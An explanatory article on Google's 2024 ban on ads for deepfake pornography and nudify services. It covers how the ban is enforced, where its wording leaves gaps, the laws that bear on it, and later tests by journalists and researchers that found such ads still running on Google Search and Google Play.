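# Google's 2024 ban on ads for deepfake pornography and nudify services

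## Nudify services, Google's ads and the reports before May 2024

On 1 May 2024, Google announced that it would ban advertisers from promoting services that create sexually explicit or nude synthetic images, with enforcement starting on 30 May. The announcement concerned deepfake pornography, which is sexual images or video, made or altered with AI, that show a real person in something that did not happen. It most directly affected advertisers that run nudify services, which are websites, apps or bots that use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image. These services are also called undressing apps or undressers. If the person in the photo has not agreed, the result is nonconsensual intimate imagery, a broader term for nude or sexual images, real or synthetic, made or shared without the subject's consent.

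Nudify services had by then become a sizeable online trade, and at least one had paid for promotion on YouTube, which Google owns.

### What a nudify service sells

A nudify service takes a customer's photo of a person and returns a version in which the person appears naked. The software is usually an image diffusion model, a kind of AI that generates pictures. Through a technique called inpainting, the model replaces a marked part of the photo, here the clothing, with new content that fits the rest. Several capable diffusion models are open source, so anyone may use them for free, but running one takes time, some skill and sometimes money. The service's operator runs the model and sells the images. In *A Revealing Picture*, a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, Lakatos (2023) found that a newcomer could often have an image within minutes of first visiting a site. Lakatos judged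 that open-source models were the main reason the trade grew in 2023.

Many of the services gave away a few images and then charged for more. Some sold credits or tokens, and Lakatos found prices from $1.99 for a single credit to $299 for a package with API access, which lets a customer's own software request images. Others sold subscriptions, some at $9.99 a month. Operators took cards through PayPal and Stripe, as well as cryptocurrency. Some sold credits through the crowdfunding site Patreon, possibly to avoid detection by payment companies that forbid the sale of nonconsensual pornography.

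The business model has changed little since. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's later Graphika study covering August 2025 to March 2026, describes services that sell prepaid units under names such as "gems" and "desires". Many also pay affiliates, outside marketers who earn a share of the revenue from customers they refer. One prominent service claims that its affiliates have made $2.6 million, a figure Patane could not verify.

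Operators have reason to advertise because they mostly sell on their own websites or inside messaging services such as Telegram and Discord, where few people would come across them by chance. They use the large platforms to find customers. Extra images cost them little to produce, so an operator can afford to pay for each visit if enough visitors go on from the free images to buy credits. Operators also have other ways to attract visitors. Lakatos found some using influencers, and all the services in the study gave customers free credits when somebody followed their referral links. Neither Graphika study estimates the share of customers who arrive through paid ads, on Google or anywhere else.

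### How a Google ad reaches a user

An advertiser opens an account with Google, writes an ad, links it to a web page or an app and chooses who should see it. For ads in Google Search, the advertiser does this mostly by bidding on search terms. Each time somebody searches for one of those terms, Google runs an automatic auction that takes into account each bid and Google's own estimate of the ad's quality. The winning ads appear as sponsored results, which are labeled as ads and sit among the unpaid results. The advertiser typically pays when a user clicks.

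Search advertising suits nudify services because a person who searches for "undress app" is already looking for one. Advertisers could still bid on that term after the ban, as Futurism noted in its coverage of a later investigation.

Advertisers can also choose audiences, for example by age or apparent interests, but Google restricts this targeting. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads Prohibits Targeting Users Based On Prohibited Content Interests* that in November 2026 Google added a line to its policy barring advertisers from targeting people by their interest in categories its ad network prohibits.

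Google sells ads on YouTube as well as in Search, and in the search results of its app store, Google Play, where Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* recorded ads for nudify apps in 2026. It also places ads on other companies' sites and apps through programmes such as AdMob, for mobile apps, and Ad Manager, for publishers with ad space to sell. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Disallow Services For Deepfake Sexual Content*, the 2024 rule applies to these programmes and to Shopping ads, which show products. A nudify service could therefore pay Google to run its ads, or earn money through Google by showing other companies' ads.

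Organic search results and paid endorsements in YouTube videos can look like Google advertising, but Google doesn't sell them. Organic results are unpaid, and Google's ranking system decides their order. For an endorsement, a company pays the video's maker directly to praise its product. Much of the reporting from before May 2024 concerned organic search, and it is somewhat unclear what the operator bought in the one well-known YouTube case.

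### The December 2023 report

That case comes from *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023), a Bloomberg article that Fortune also ran on 8 December 2023. The article's main figures come from Lakatos's study, which Graphika published the same day.

The best-known figure is 24 million visitors to undressing websites in September 2023. Lakatos identified 34 providers and got the number from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic. Murphy wrote of 24 million people, but Lakatos reported "unique visitors", so someone who used two of the sites, or one site on two devices, may have been counted more than once. The figure also doesn't show how many visitors bought anything or how they reached the sites. The only customer numbers came from the operators' own advertising, where one service claimed more than a thousand users a day and another more than 100,000.

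Murphy also reported that links advertising undressing apps had increased by more than 2,400% on social media since the start of the year. Lakatos had counted posts and comments on Reddit and X that contained referral links to 34 websites and 52 Telegram channels. There were 1,280 in the whole of 2022 and over 32,100 in 2023 up to the time of the count, a rise of 2,408%. Users and automated accounts posted the links, often in reply to somebody who had mentioned the subject. Nobody bought placement from the platforms, so the links were not ads in the sense relevant to Google's rule. The rise is good evidence that undressing services were being marketed much more heavily, but it does not show how many ads Google sold. Lakatos did not discuss Google's ads.

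Murphy's own finding about Google, reported in one sentence, was that one of the apps had paid for sponsored content on YouTube and came first in a search for the word "nudify". Murphy did not name the app, describe the content, or specify whether the search was on YouTube or Google or whether the top position was paid for. "Sponsored content" could mean an ad bought from Google or a deal with the maker of a video.

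A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company does not allow ads "that contain sexually explicit content", that it had reviewed "the ads in question" and that it was removing those that broke its policies. Google thus treated at least some of the material as advertising under its own rules. It did not disclose how many ads there were or how many it removed.

The rule that Google cited also fits the case poorly. It covered the content of ads, and an ad for a nudify service need not contain any nudity. The 2024 rule would address this gap. Lakatos had already found services that presented themselves as AI art tools or photo galleries. Patane later documented more elaborate disguises on Facebook, where ads promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos next to blurred pictures of women and linked to domains with harmless names. Some of those domains were set up to show an innocent page to automated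 checkers and the real one to human visitors. These examples do not establish what the YouTube ads of 2023 looked like, but they show why a rule against explicit ads would miss many ads for explicit services.

TikTok had blocked searches for "undress" and warned users that the word may be associated with content that violates its guidelines. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began blocking search terms linked to undressing apps after Bloomberg sent it questions. X and Reddit, where Lakatos had counted the referral links, did not respond to Bloomberg. Murphy reported no block on search terms at Google.

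These responses deal with different things, so ranking them would be a mistake. Blocking a search term makes it harder for users to look for a service, but the service can still buy ads that appear to people looking for something else. Patane was still finding nudify ads on Meta's platforms years later. Google removed particular ads after a journalist asked about them, but announced no change to the terms advertisers could bid on or to the rule itself.

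### Other pressure between January and April 2024

Google was widely criticised over deepfake pornography in the following months, nearly always about organic search. In January 2024 NBC News searched Google and Bing for the names of 36 female celebrities, each with the word "deepfakes". NBC Washington reported that, with safe-search filters off, nonconsensual deepfake images or links to deepfake videos were among the top Google results for 34 of the names and the top Bing results for 35. PetaPixel's *Google and Bing Put AI Deepfake Porn at Top* (2024) adds that tools advertising the ability to make such images appeared alongside them. The later ban covered ads for similar tools, but NBC News tested ordinary search results, and a site can advertise its abilities on its own pages without buying an ad.

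In March the columnist Nicholas Kristof accused Google of "recklessly directing traffic" to deepfake sites, in a column reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune as *The online degradation of women and girls* (2024). He described a Google search in which seven of the top ten video results were explicit videos involving female celebrities. The same search returned ten out of ten on Bing and none on Yahoo, so a search engine could evidently avoid them. Cathy Edwards, a Google vice president for search, promised "additional safeguards on Google Search" in a statement responding to Kristof, but ads did not come up in the exchange.

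The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group, was also asking Google that month to remove whole deepfake websites from its search results, as it had first done in 2021. It cited a Wired report that Google had received more than 13,000 copyright complaints about content on such sites, many from women trying to get videos of themselves removed from the results.

Other reporting dealt more directly with advertising. The Hindu's account of the May announcement described apps that appeared non-sexual in Google's ads or on Google Play but were promoted on porn sites as tools for making sexual content. 404 Media, a technology news site, exposed one such app, which did face swaps. Face-swap apps put one person's face on another person's body and can have harmless uses. Google suspended the app from Google Play for breaking the store's rule on how developers promote their apps.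 The ads that broke the rule ran on deepfake porn sites, and 404 Media did not report that Google had sold them.

Members of Congress do not appear to have written to Google about its ads in these four months. Two letters that could be mistaken for earlier pressure came later. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) published one from its chair, Richard Durbin, dated 17 June, which lists NBC News and Bloomberg reports from 2023 on how Google Search led users to deepfake sites. Durbin welcomed the ad ban as a step already taken, and none of his eight questions mentions ads. The Office of Rep. Pfluger (2024) released the other, dated 25 November, in which a bipartisan group of House members complained about Google's ads, saying that promotion of nudify apps had continued despite the ban.

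### Whether Google named a cause

Google's notice to advertisers, *Update to Inappropriate Content Policy (May 2024)* (2024), states the prohibition, the penalty and the date, but gives no reason for any of them. The parallel notice for Shopping ads, *Policy update* (2024), offers only a general commitment to "a safe and respectful advertising environment".

A Google spokesperson went a little further in a statement to 404 Media, quoted in Orosa's *Google Says 'No Way' to Deepfake Ads With New Updates*. The spokesperson said that Google's existing policies "have typically prevented the promotion of deepfake pornography services" and that the update was meant to make the prohibition clear whether or not the content was sexually explicit. The word "typically" implies that some ads had got through, but the spokesperson did not mention the YouTube case, Graphika's study or any outside complaint.

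The case for the Bloomberg article as a cause rests on timing and subject. It appeared almost five months before the announcement, it concerned paid promotion on a Google platform, and Google had to defend itself with a rule that did not quite fit. By then, if not earlier, the company knew that nudify services were trying to advertise with it. The article is probably the best single candidate, but other explanations fit the dates about as well. Faked nude images of Taylor Swift had caused an outcry in January. By late April, 404 Media's reporting had led Apple to remove three deepfake apps from its store, although a few days seems a short time to write a new rule for several ad programmes. Google was also working on the problem in its search engine. In mid-May, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company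 was pushing such sites down in organic results, and search traffic to the two largest had been falling since April. The ad rule may have been part of a wider effort that no single article set off. Google has not published any internal records that could settle the question.

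## What the rule prohibits and how Google enforces it

The ban is one clause in Google's policy on inappropriate content, followed by a few examples and a penalty. It covers synthetic nudity of any kind, not just deepfake pornography. It is much less clear about apps that can make such images but don't advertise that they can.

### The notice of 1 May 2024

Google prohibited content "promoting the creation or distribution of synthetic content" altered or generated "to be sexually explicit or contain nudity". "Altered" fits nudify services, which start from a photo, and "generated" fits models that create an entire image from a text description. "Distribution" covers sites that share such images without making them.

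Google gave three non-exhaustive examples of what the rule covers: sites or apps that claim to generate deepfake pornography, instructions for making it, and "endorsing or comparing deepfake pornography services". The last would cover review pages that rank the "best" undressing apps. Without it, an operator could have affiliates advertise through such pages instead of buying ads itself.

Google's *Inappropriate content*, the current version of the parent policy, covers both an ad and its destination, the page or app that opens when a user clicks. An ad showing a fully dressed woman can therefore break the rule because of the website it links to. Google may also consult the advertiser's account and third-party sources.

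The clause ends with the words "as described above", but nothing above it defines nudity. Google defines it in a separate policy, which matters for apps whose images stop short of full nudity.

A separate notice for Shopping ads barred the promotion of services that "generate, distribute, or store" synthetic sexual or nude content. The main notice has no equivalent of "store", which on a plain reading extends the Shopping ban to sites that keep a customer's images without showing them to anyone else. The Shopping notice contains no penalty and gives the start date only as "in May". Adegbola, in *Google restricts promotion of deep fake sexual content*, reported that enforcement began on 1 May for Shopping ads and would begin on 30 May for other ads, whereas Search Engine Roundtable gave 30 May for all ads. Adegbola's account is more specific and probably right. The difference can't have mattered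 much to nudify services, since Shopping ads are for products in a merchant's catalogue.

### The gap in the older rule

The older rule against explicit ads might not cover a tame ad for a nudify service, and its landing page might have only an upload button and a price list. The Hindu went further and reported that Google had no ban on promoting such services.

The gap was probably narrower than that. Google was already reviewing ad destinations by 2021, and its spokesperson told 404 Media, in the statement Orosa quoted, that it had "long prohibited both sexually explicit and non-consensual sexual content" on its ad platforms. A reviewer who recognised a nudify service could have rejected its ads as promoting non-consensual content. But the advertiser could reasonably reply that neither the ad nor the site showed anything explicit, and that a customer might upload a picture of himself. That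 argument stopped working on 30 May 2024, when Google began to also consider what the service offered to make.

Michael Aciman, a Google spokesperson, told The Verge that the update was meant "to explicitly prohibit" ads for services that offer deepfake pornography or synthetic nudes, according to the New York Post's *Google bans deepfake-porn ads as ‘egregious’ AI nudes surge* (2024). This can fit with Google's claim that its earlier policies had "typically" stopped such ads, because the company may well have thought it could already reject them and wanted that power in writing. Neither statement came with figures, so "typically" could mean nearly always or a bit more than half the time.

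### Suspension, and whether a warning comes first

Google classifies a breach as "egregious", its term for violations that are unlawful or pose significant harm to users. It suspends the advertiser's accounts "upon detection and without prior warning" and does not let the advertiser return. Unlike disapproval, which blocks a single ad, suspension stops every ad the advertiser runs.

The penalty predates the 2024 ban. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Sexually Explicit Content Policy Seen As Egregious Policy Violations* (2021) reported that Google would treat violations of its sexually explicit content policy as egregious from 1 December 2021 and phase in enforcement over about four weeks. The 2024 update applied that penalty to a type of business that could previously claim the policy did not cover it.

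Google gives no warning or strikes before suspending an advertiser who breaks the deepfake clause. For most other violations, Google's overview of account suspensions describes a warning at least seven days before suspension. It also describes a strike system for repeat violations, in which the first strike freezes the account for three days, the second freezes it for seven, and the third suspends it. A suspension under the deepfake clause applies worldwide, and Google may also suspend related accounts and any new ones the advertiser tries to open.

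Advertisers have at least six months to appeal a permanent suspension, and Google reinstates accounts in "compelling circumstances", such as a mistake. Advertisers in the EU may have further options under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The bigger weakness is that a lifetime ban only works if Google recognises an operator who comes back. Somebody with a new company, domain and payment card looks like a new customer.

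Under Google's notice, ordinary Google Ads accounts that break the rule get no warning before suspension. Google's enforcement page, in a copy stored on 3 May 2024, distinguished egregious violations from those that get seven days' notice. Adegbola wrote in the trade press that month that Google would issue a warning and that continued violations could then lead to suspension, but this is wrong for ordinary accounts.

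The confusion probably comes from Merchant Center, the system through which shops supply products for Shopping ads. There, Google normally emails a warning with a deadline, and the products may keep appearing, with limited visibility, until the deadline passes. Adegbola's article was largely about Shopping ads, and Google's Shopping notice did not specify a penalty that would replace this procedure. But egregious violations can also lead to suspension in Merchant Center, so a nudify service could not count on a warning there either.

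Google's current policy page, *Sexually explicit content*, is slightly unclear about when accounts are suspended. Below the penalty, it advises advertisers to remove an ad they cannot fix, to avoid suspension "for repeated policy violations". Similar advice appears on at least one other Google policy page and is probably standard text. Still, Google may sometimes block a nudify ad without suspending the account, and only evidence about particular advertisers could show how often this happens.

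Orosa reported that publishers who broke the rule could lose their accounts too. Google acts against the pages and apps that carry its ads through a separate process from the one it uses for advertisers.

### How Google reviews ads

Google checks ads with both software and people, The Hindu reported in May 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Review Process Uses AI & Human Evaluation For Policy Violations* (2025) reproduced a fuller description that Google added to its policy pages in March 2025. AI models trained on past decisions by human reviewers block ads they identify as violations. When a decision depends on context, the software flags the ad for trained staff, whose decisions Google uses to train the models further. Google also considers user complaints, regulators' warnings and other outside sources.

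Careful nudify services are hard to catch from the ad alone. iDrop News' *Is Apple Finally Cracking Down on Deepfake AI Image Apps?* describes an app that Apple's store listed as an "art generator" while its ads on Instagram offered to "undress any girl for free". Software can easily block the Instagram wording. An ad that called the app an art generator would look like many legitimate ads, and a reviewer would have to try the app or find its other advertising to learn what it was for.

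Operators can also use cloaking, which means showing ad reviewers one page and users another. Patane found this behind nudify ads on Facebook. Google suspends accounts for cloaking as well, but it first has to detect the cloaking. Its description of the review process includes no error rates for nudify or other ads.

### Four uncertain cases

The rule covers sites that generate nude pictures of people who do not exist, even though all of Google's examples concern deepfake pornography, which shows real people. The clause applies to synthetic content that contains nudity and has no condition about consent, and Aciman's statement mentioned "synthetic nude content" alongside deepfake pornography. The rule would also cover an adult performer selling AI-made nudes of herself. Google is stricter here than it is with nudity in general. Its separate *Sexual content* policy allows ads that feature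 nudity to run in Google Search, depending on the user's age, search terms and SafeSearch setting and on local law.

The rule is harder to apply to a face-swap app with a harmless description. Vice's *A Popular Face Swap App Is Advertising Deepfakes on Porn Sites* described one whose store listings suggested making a friend or a boss dance, while its ads on porn sites offered AI porn within seconds. Google's example concerns apps that "claim to generate" deepfake pornography, and if this app bought a Google ad that mentioned only the dancing, neither the ad nor the listing would make that claim. But Google may consult third-party sources, and if it found the porn-site ads, it would have good grounds for suspension. If the developer had made no such claim anywhere, and users had discovered on their own that they could misuse the app, the clause probably would not apply. People can misuse many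 image editors, so a rule based on capability alone would cover much of the industry.

An app that only puts people into bikinis probably falls outside the clause, unless its developer sells it as a way to undress people. The clause mentions only nudity, which Google's Sexual content policy defines as exposed intimate body parts, even if blurred or censored. That policy has a separate category, "partial nudity", for images such as mostly exposed buttocks. Google has not confirmed that the policy's definition of nudity applies to the deepfake clause. A reviewer could also treat the ad as sexually suggestive, but the consequences are milder. Google limits where such ads may run and gives at least seven days' warning before any suspension. A test of Google's enforcement that counts every bikini app as a breach will therefore show more breaches than the wording supports.

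Google wrote no exception for journalism into the clause, and it lists "comparing" services as an example of a violation. A newspaper should still be able to advertise its own investigation of nudify services, because reporting on a service is different from promoting it. But if a reporter tested six apps and described which gave the most realistic results, an automated system could easily mistake the article for an affiliate's review page. The newspaper would probably win its appeal, but only after its account had been suspended.

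### Google Play's separate rules

Google Play has separate rules that apply to apps whether or not their developers buy ads from Google. The store policy, Google's *Inappropriate Content*, bars apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if the developer labels them as pranks. This line was already in a copy of the policy stored on 12 May 2024, under the heading *Let's build the world's most trusted source for apps and games*, so it predates enforcement of the ad ban. The store policy also covers sexually suggestive pictures of "minimally clothed" people, so Google could accept ads for a bikini app that still breaks the store's rules. Unlike the ad clause, the store policy has an exception for nudity with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose.

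Another store rule, the App Promotion policy, covers how developers advertise their apps, including on sites where Google sells no ads. Google used it against the face-swap app that 404 Media found advertising on deepfake porn sites. According to 404 Media, the violations listed in the policy include using "sexually explicit ads" to send people to an app's Google Play listing.

Google removed the app at least eight days before it announced the ad ban, so the removal cannot have been a result of the ban. 404 Media's report of the removal has no visible date, but iDrop News quotes a follow-up in which 404 Media wrote that its reporting "this year" had led Google to remove the app. PetaPixel's *Apple Battles AI Deepfake Apps But the War Looks Unwinnable* (2024) dates that follow-up to 26 April 2024. Google confirmed the suspension on a Tuesday, so it must have done so no later than 23 April.

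It suggests that Google was already becoming stricter. When the same reporters first wrote about such apps in 2022, Google and Apple left the apps in their stores and only required the developers to stop running the ads. One developer kept running them until 404 Media reported on its app again.

By August 2026 Google was presenting its store and ad rules as parts of one effort. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, a post for Android developers, Aquino (2026) explained that Google enforces its App Promotion policy whenever an app advertises nudifying abilities on any platform, even if the app doesn't have them. Developers are also responsible for ads their contractors create. Google bars apps removed for nonconsensual intimate imagery from advertising or earning money across its platforms. If this works as Aquino describes, a developer whose harmless-looking face-swap app is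 removed from the store for such imagery can no longer keep buying Google ads for it.

### Changes since 2024

The deepfake clause itself has not changed. Google has only rearranged the examples, so that instructions now share a line with sites and apps.

Google's *Update to the Inappropriate Content* (October 2025) changed a related rule on child sexual abuse material, which covers real, fictional and AI-generated content. An ad for a service that digitally undresses children would therefore break this rule too. The penalty is the same immediate suspension, and Google may also report the advertiser to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that receives such reports.

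The other change is the limit on targeting that Schwartz reported in November 2026. Google's list of prohibited categories includes inappropriate content, the policy that contains the deepfake clause, so the maker of a lawful product, such as a dating app, can no longer target ads at people based on their interest in nudify services. But the new sentence is in Google's personalised advertising policy and does not mention search terms, so advertisers can probably still bid on "undress app".

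### Whether the law reaches the ads

Google's rule is a condition of doing business with Google, and the harshest penalty for breaking it is that Google stops doing business with the advertiser. Newer laws carry heavier penalties, but legislators wrote them mainly to address the images or the tools.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person, including realistic synthetic images, without consent, if certain other conditions are met. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not ban nudify services, so advertising one does not by itself violate it. An advertiser could violate the Act if an ad displayed a nudified picture of a real woman, because the ad would publish the image.

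The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 targets the creation and supply of nudification tools. An operator who advertises a tool to British customers is effectively showing that they intend to supply it, so the ad could be useful evidence. A company that only sold the advertising space is not obviously a supplier. To prosecute such a company, prosecutors would probably have to rely on the general law against encouraging or assisting a crime, and prove what the company knew or believed about the ad.

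The EU's ban on nudification apps, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is an amendment to the AI Act. The AI Act's prohibitions cover those who put AI systems on the market or into service and those who use them, but not those who sell ads for them. Google may be more exposed under the Digital Services Act, which defines illegal content broadly enough to include information about an unlawful service. If someone notifies Google of an ad for a banned app and Google leaves it up, the company could lose the liability protection that the Digital Services Act gives hosts.

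## Tests of whether the ads continued

Ads for nudify services were still running on Google Search about two months after enforcement began, and on Google Play nearly two years after. Journalists and campaigners found these ads by entering search terms and recording the ads that appeared. Their tests were too small to show how many such ads ran, or whether there were fewer than before the ban.

### Google Search in August 2024

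Alexios Mantzarlis ran the earliest of these tests for his newsletter Faked Up. Over one week in the summer of 2024, he searched Google for nine phrases related to AI undressing and got 15 different ads, which led to ten apps or websites.

On 31 July, Google announced that it would lower the search ranking of sites from which it had removed a lot of fake explicit imagery. Mantzarlis welcomed the change but noted that it would mostly miss nudify services, which typically don't host the images their customers make. But Google had promised to ban ads for these services, and he wrote that it was "breaking that promise".

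The ten apps and sites varied. Ptool, which the ban plainly covers, advertised an "AI outfit generator" that "lets you remove clothes". The ban also plainly covers MyDreams, which had run at least 15 Google ads. MyDreams made images with a model built only for pornography and suggested the names of female celebrities, such as Margot Robbie, as tags.

JustDone is a harder case because it appeared to have run hundreds of Google ads, mostly for legitimate uses of AI, and only a couple offered an "Undresser ai". Those few would justify suspending the whole account, but a reviewer who sampled JustDone's ads would probably see nothing wrong. Mantzarlis found it hard to tell how far nonconsensual imagery was the main use of some of the tools he found, so his result is better described as ten advertised apps or sites than as ten dedicated nudify services.

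404 Media followed up on the newsletter and reported promoted results for searches such as "undress apps" and "best deepfake nudes". A Google spokesperson replied that the company had reviewed "the ad in question" and permanently suspended the advertiser. This is good evidence that Google applied the harshest penalty in its policy at least once, but the reply concerns only one ad, and Mantzarlis had found 15. Futurism quoted what looks like an earlier version of the statement, in which Google was "actively investigating" and promised to suspend any advertiser that broke the rule. Google did not say how many it later suspended. Mantzarlis expected most of the ads to disappear soon after he published, but no one appears to have published a repeat of his searches to confirm that they did.

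According to Futurism, the spokesperson did not address 404 Media's question about why advertisers could pay to appear on searches for "undress app". This may be partly because advertisers didn't have to choose that phrase. By default, Google also shows ads on searches it considers related to an advertiser's chosen terms, so a company that bid on "AI photo editor" might appear under "undress app" without choosing it. Google's matching system would then be part of the problem, though an advertiser whose own text offered an undresser would still be at fault. Google could refuse to sell any ads on such searches. It would lose few legitimate advertisers, although a charity that helps victims might be one of them.

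Mantzarlis thought the ads ran because of "classifier and/or human mistakes", not because Google let them through on purpose. A classifier here is the software that sorts ads into acceptable and unacceptable ones. He also wrote that Google was not getting rich from these sites. 404 Media and Futurism emphasized the money more, describing Google as profiting from the apps.

Both accounts can be true. Google would have earned something from any ad that users clicked, whether or not anyone at the company knew what the ad was for. The sums were probably trivial for Google, so it is unlikely to have kept the ads deliberately. Error is a convincing explanation for JustDone's two ads among hundreds. It is less convincing for MyDreams, where Google's checks failed even though the site's purpose was obvious and it had at least 15 ads. Mantzarlis similarly concluded that nudify services were a known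 problem, and that their continued ability to advertise suggested the teams working on it needed more resources.

### Why there is no total

A single sponsored result proves that an ad ran, but counting the ads is much harder because a tester sees only those that win the auction for a particular search at a particular time. Mantzarlis chose phrases on which nudify services would want to appear, so his 15 ads are weak evidence about Google Search as a whole. He may also have missed ads shown to people in other places. Silverman, Mantzarlis and Keels (2026) described a similar small test in *Briefing*. Seven searches from the United States for help with removing intimate images returned 12 ads, and the same searches from Italy returned ads for different companies.

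Mantzarlis's test cannot show whether the ban reduced the number of ads, because it has no baseline from the same searches before 30 May 2024. The 15 ads he found could be what was left of several hundred, or about as many as he would have found in April.

Researchers could get closer to a total by using Google's ad library, the Ads Transparency Center. Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported* describes how a team from New York University and Radboud University automatically searched 188,000 software ads from this archive for scareware, which frightens people into installing or buying something. The team found that an ad, or the web domain behind it, could keep running after someone reported it to Google. A similar study of nudify ads would give a minimum count and might show whether suspended operators came back, but it would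 miss ads that look like ordinary promotions for photo editors.

On 2 June 2025, two weeks after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, Indicator reported that ten nudify services had a presence on large platforms, including Apple, Google, Meta, Telegram and X. The count doesn't measure Google ads alone, because it combines all the platforms and, according to the report's subtitle, covers "ads, apps, and verified accounts". A service with an app on Google Play could be one of the ten without having bought a Google ad. Indicator's larger counts that September, in *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta*, concern Meta's platforms.

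### Sponsored apps on Google Play in April 2026

The most detailed evidence about Google's ads since 2024 comes from its app store. Tech Transparency Project (TTP), the research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, published *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* on 15 April 2026. To test Google Play, TTP used an Android phone and a new account with no other activity, so that earlier searches could not influence the results. It searched for "nudify", "undress", "deepfake", "deepnude", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW" ("not safe for work"), then downloaded the first ten apps for each term.

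The seven searches returned 49 different apps. TTP tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of fictional women, using only their free features, and found that 20 could undress the women. One of these, FaceTool, appeared in searches for both "face swap" and "deepfake" and put a clothed woman's face on a topless body without any warning.

This finding concerns search results and provides little evidence about advertising. TTP counted sponsored apps that appeared among the first ten results, but most of the discussion of the 20 apps concerns ordinary listings, which don't require payment to Google. TTP's category was also broad, covering apps that could show a woman "scantily clad". When an app had no free features, TTP sometimes judged it by the templates on display. DreamFace and RemakeFace, which had produced nudity in TTP's January tests, now produced nothing more revealing than bikinis.

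TTP's search for "AI NSFW" on Google Play returned a sponsored app, Talkie, at the top of the results. That search and one for "adult AI" also produced a scrolling row of dozens of sponsored apps, headed "Suggested for You", about halfway through the first ten results. The row held the same apps both times, and TTP described many of them as "blatantly pornographic". A fifth ad that TTP named was for an app called Videa. It appeared in a search for "nudie video apps", a phrase Google Play suggested when a tester began typing "nudify".

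| Sponsored app | Where the ad appeared | What TTP saw in the app | Does the ad rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic AI | "Suggested for You" row | Template for removing the clothes of a real person in a photo | Yes |
| SwapX PRO | "Suggested for You" row | Video of a clothed woman taking off her top | Probably |
| Collart | "Suggested for You" row | Bikini image; app blocked a request for nudity | Probably not by March 2026 |
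| Talkie | Top of results for "AI NSFW" | Bikini image; app blocked a request for nudity | Probably not |
| Videa | Results for "nudie video apps" | Bikini and lingerie templates; no free features to test | Unclear |

Magic AI is the clearest breach. One template, called "AI remove clothes", showed the same woman dressed and naked, with instructions to upload a photo of a real person. Another offered to turn a portrait into a scene of forced sex. TTP did not pay for the subscription needed to use the templates, but under Google's rule, claiming to create such images is enough for a breach.

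TTP reported no equally direct claim by SwapX PRO. Its home page sorted video templates into categories such as "Erotic Uniform" and "Underwear", and SwapX PRO produced nudity in response to a request that TTP typed in. The developer would have a weak argument that this was a moderation failure rather than the service on sale, because the home page offered those categories and SwapX PRO made no attempt to block the request.

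Whether an ad for an app would break the rule can change quickly. In January, Collart turned a photo of a clothed woman into a video of her undressing and standing naked in a street, so an ad for it then would probably have broken the rule. When TTP tried similar wording in March, the app blocked it, and the remaining problem was an image showing a red bikini. The same goes for Talkie. TTP may be right that such images violate Google Play's store policy, but they probably fall outside the ad rule.

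Google may be more lenient about bikinis than TTP is, even under the store rules. A lawyer for Reface, a face-swap app whose home page showed bikini templates and Playboy covers, told TTP that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it "in full compliance". Google did not confirm this.

On this reading, TTP named five sponsored apps and documented one clear breach of the ad rule and one probable breach. There were almost certainly more in those searches, because TTP described only three of the dozens of apps in the row and the rule also covers pornographic image generators.

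### The replies to the April report

Dan Jackson, a Google spokesperson, told TTP that Google had suspended many of the apps in the report and that enforcement was continuing. TTP said Google had removed seven. In 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*, Jackson added that Google Play does not allow apps with sexual content. He did not explain how Magic AI had been able to buy an ad or say whether its developer could still advertise. Google also did not answer TTP's questions about how nudify apps pass its reviews and what it does with the revenue from apps that break its rules.

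TTP suggested that revenue from nudify apps might explain why Google and Apple had been "less than vigilant". Google earns money from these apps through both ads and its share of in-app payments, but TTP offers no evidence about how either company made its decisions. Its $122 million estimate is for the lifetime revenue of the nudify apps it found in both stores, not Google's income from advertising them.

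Collart's developer promised to review its "advertising keywords and search associations" so that the app would not "unintentionally appear" for inappropriate searches. If this is true, Collart's ad reached people searching for "AI NSFW" by accident, which would partly answer the question that Google left open in 2024. But the developer has an obvious reason to call the placement an accident. Videa's developer said it had strengthened moderation and planned to raise the app's age rating from "Everyone" to 18+. The developers of Magic AI, SwapX PRO and Talkie did not respond.

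### Teenage accounts and blocked search terms

TTP tested the stores again later in the year, this time posing as a 13-year-old boy in the United States. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (Tech Transparency Project, 2026), published on 19 October, it used two new accounts on each store, one with parental controls. It searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps for each. Google blocked four of the terms outright ("nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake"), all of which had worked on TTP's ordinary test account in April.

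TTP reported that in the October test, both Apple and Google served the teenage accounts ads for nudify apps as well as listings. Képernyőidő's *Négyéveseknek is ajánlott volt olyan alkalmazás, amellyel hamis meztelen képeket lehet készíteni* (2026), an article on a Hungarian site about children and screens, reports ads for 13 apps on the Apple accounts and for five on the Google accounts. In some cases TTP could not tell whether the platform or an outside ad network had served the ad. Google therefore sold ads for at most five of the apps TTP identified.

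It is also unclear how many of the five would break the ad rule. TTP again counted apps that could put a woman in a bikini or lingerie, and its total of 135 across the two stores included general editors such as CapCut and Picsart. According to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026), TTP did not specify how many of the 135 could produce full nudity.

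Within this one test, the Google account with parental controls reached 51 of the apps, and the account without them reached 47. Parental controls can't plausibly have made more nudify apps available, so the difference probably reflects ordinary variation between accounts or searches. A drop from, say, eight advertised apps in one test to five in the next would so be very weak evidence that advertising had declined.

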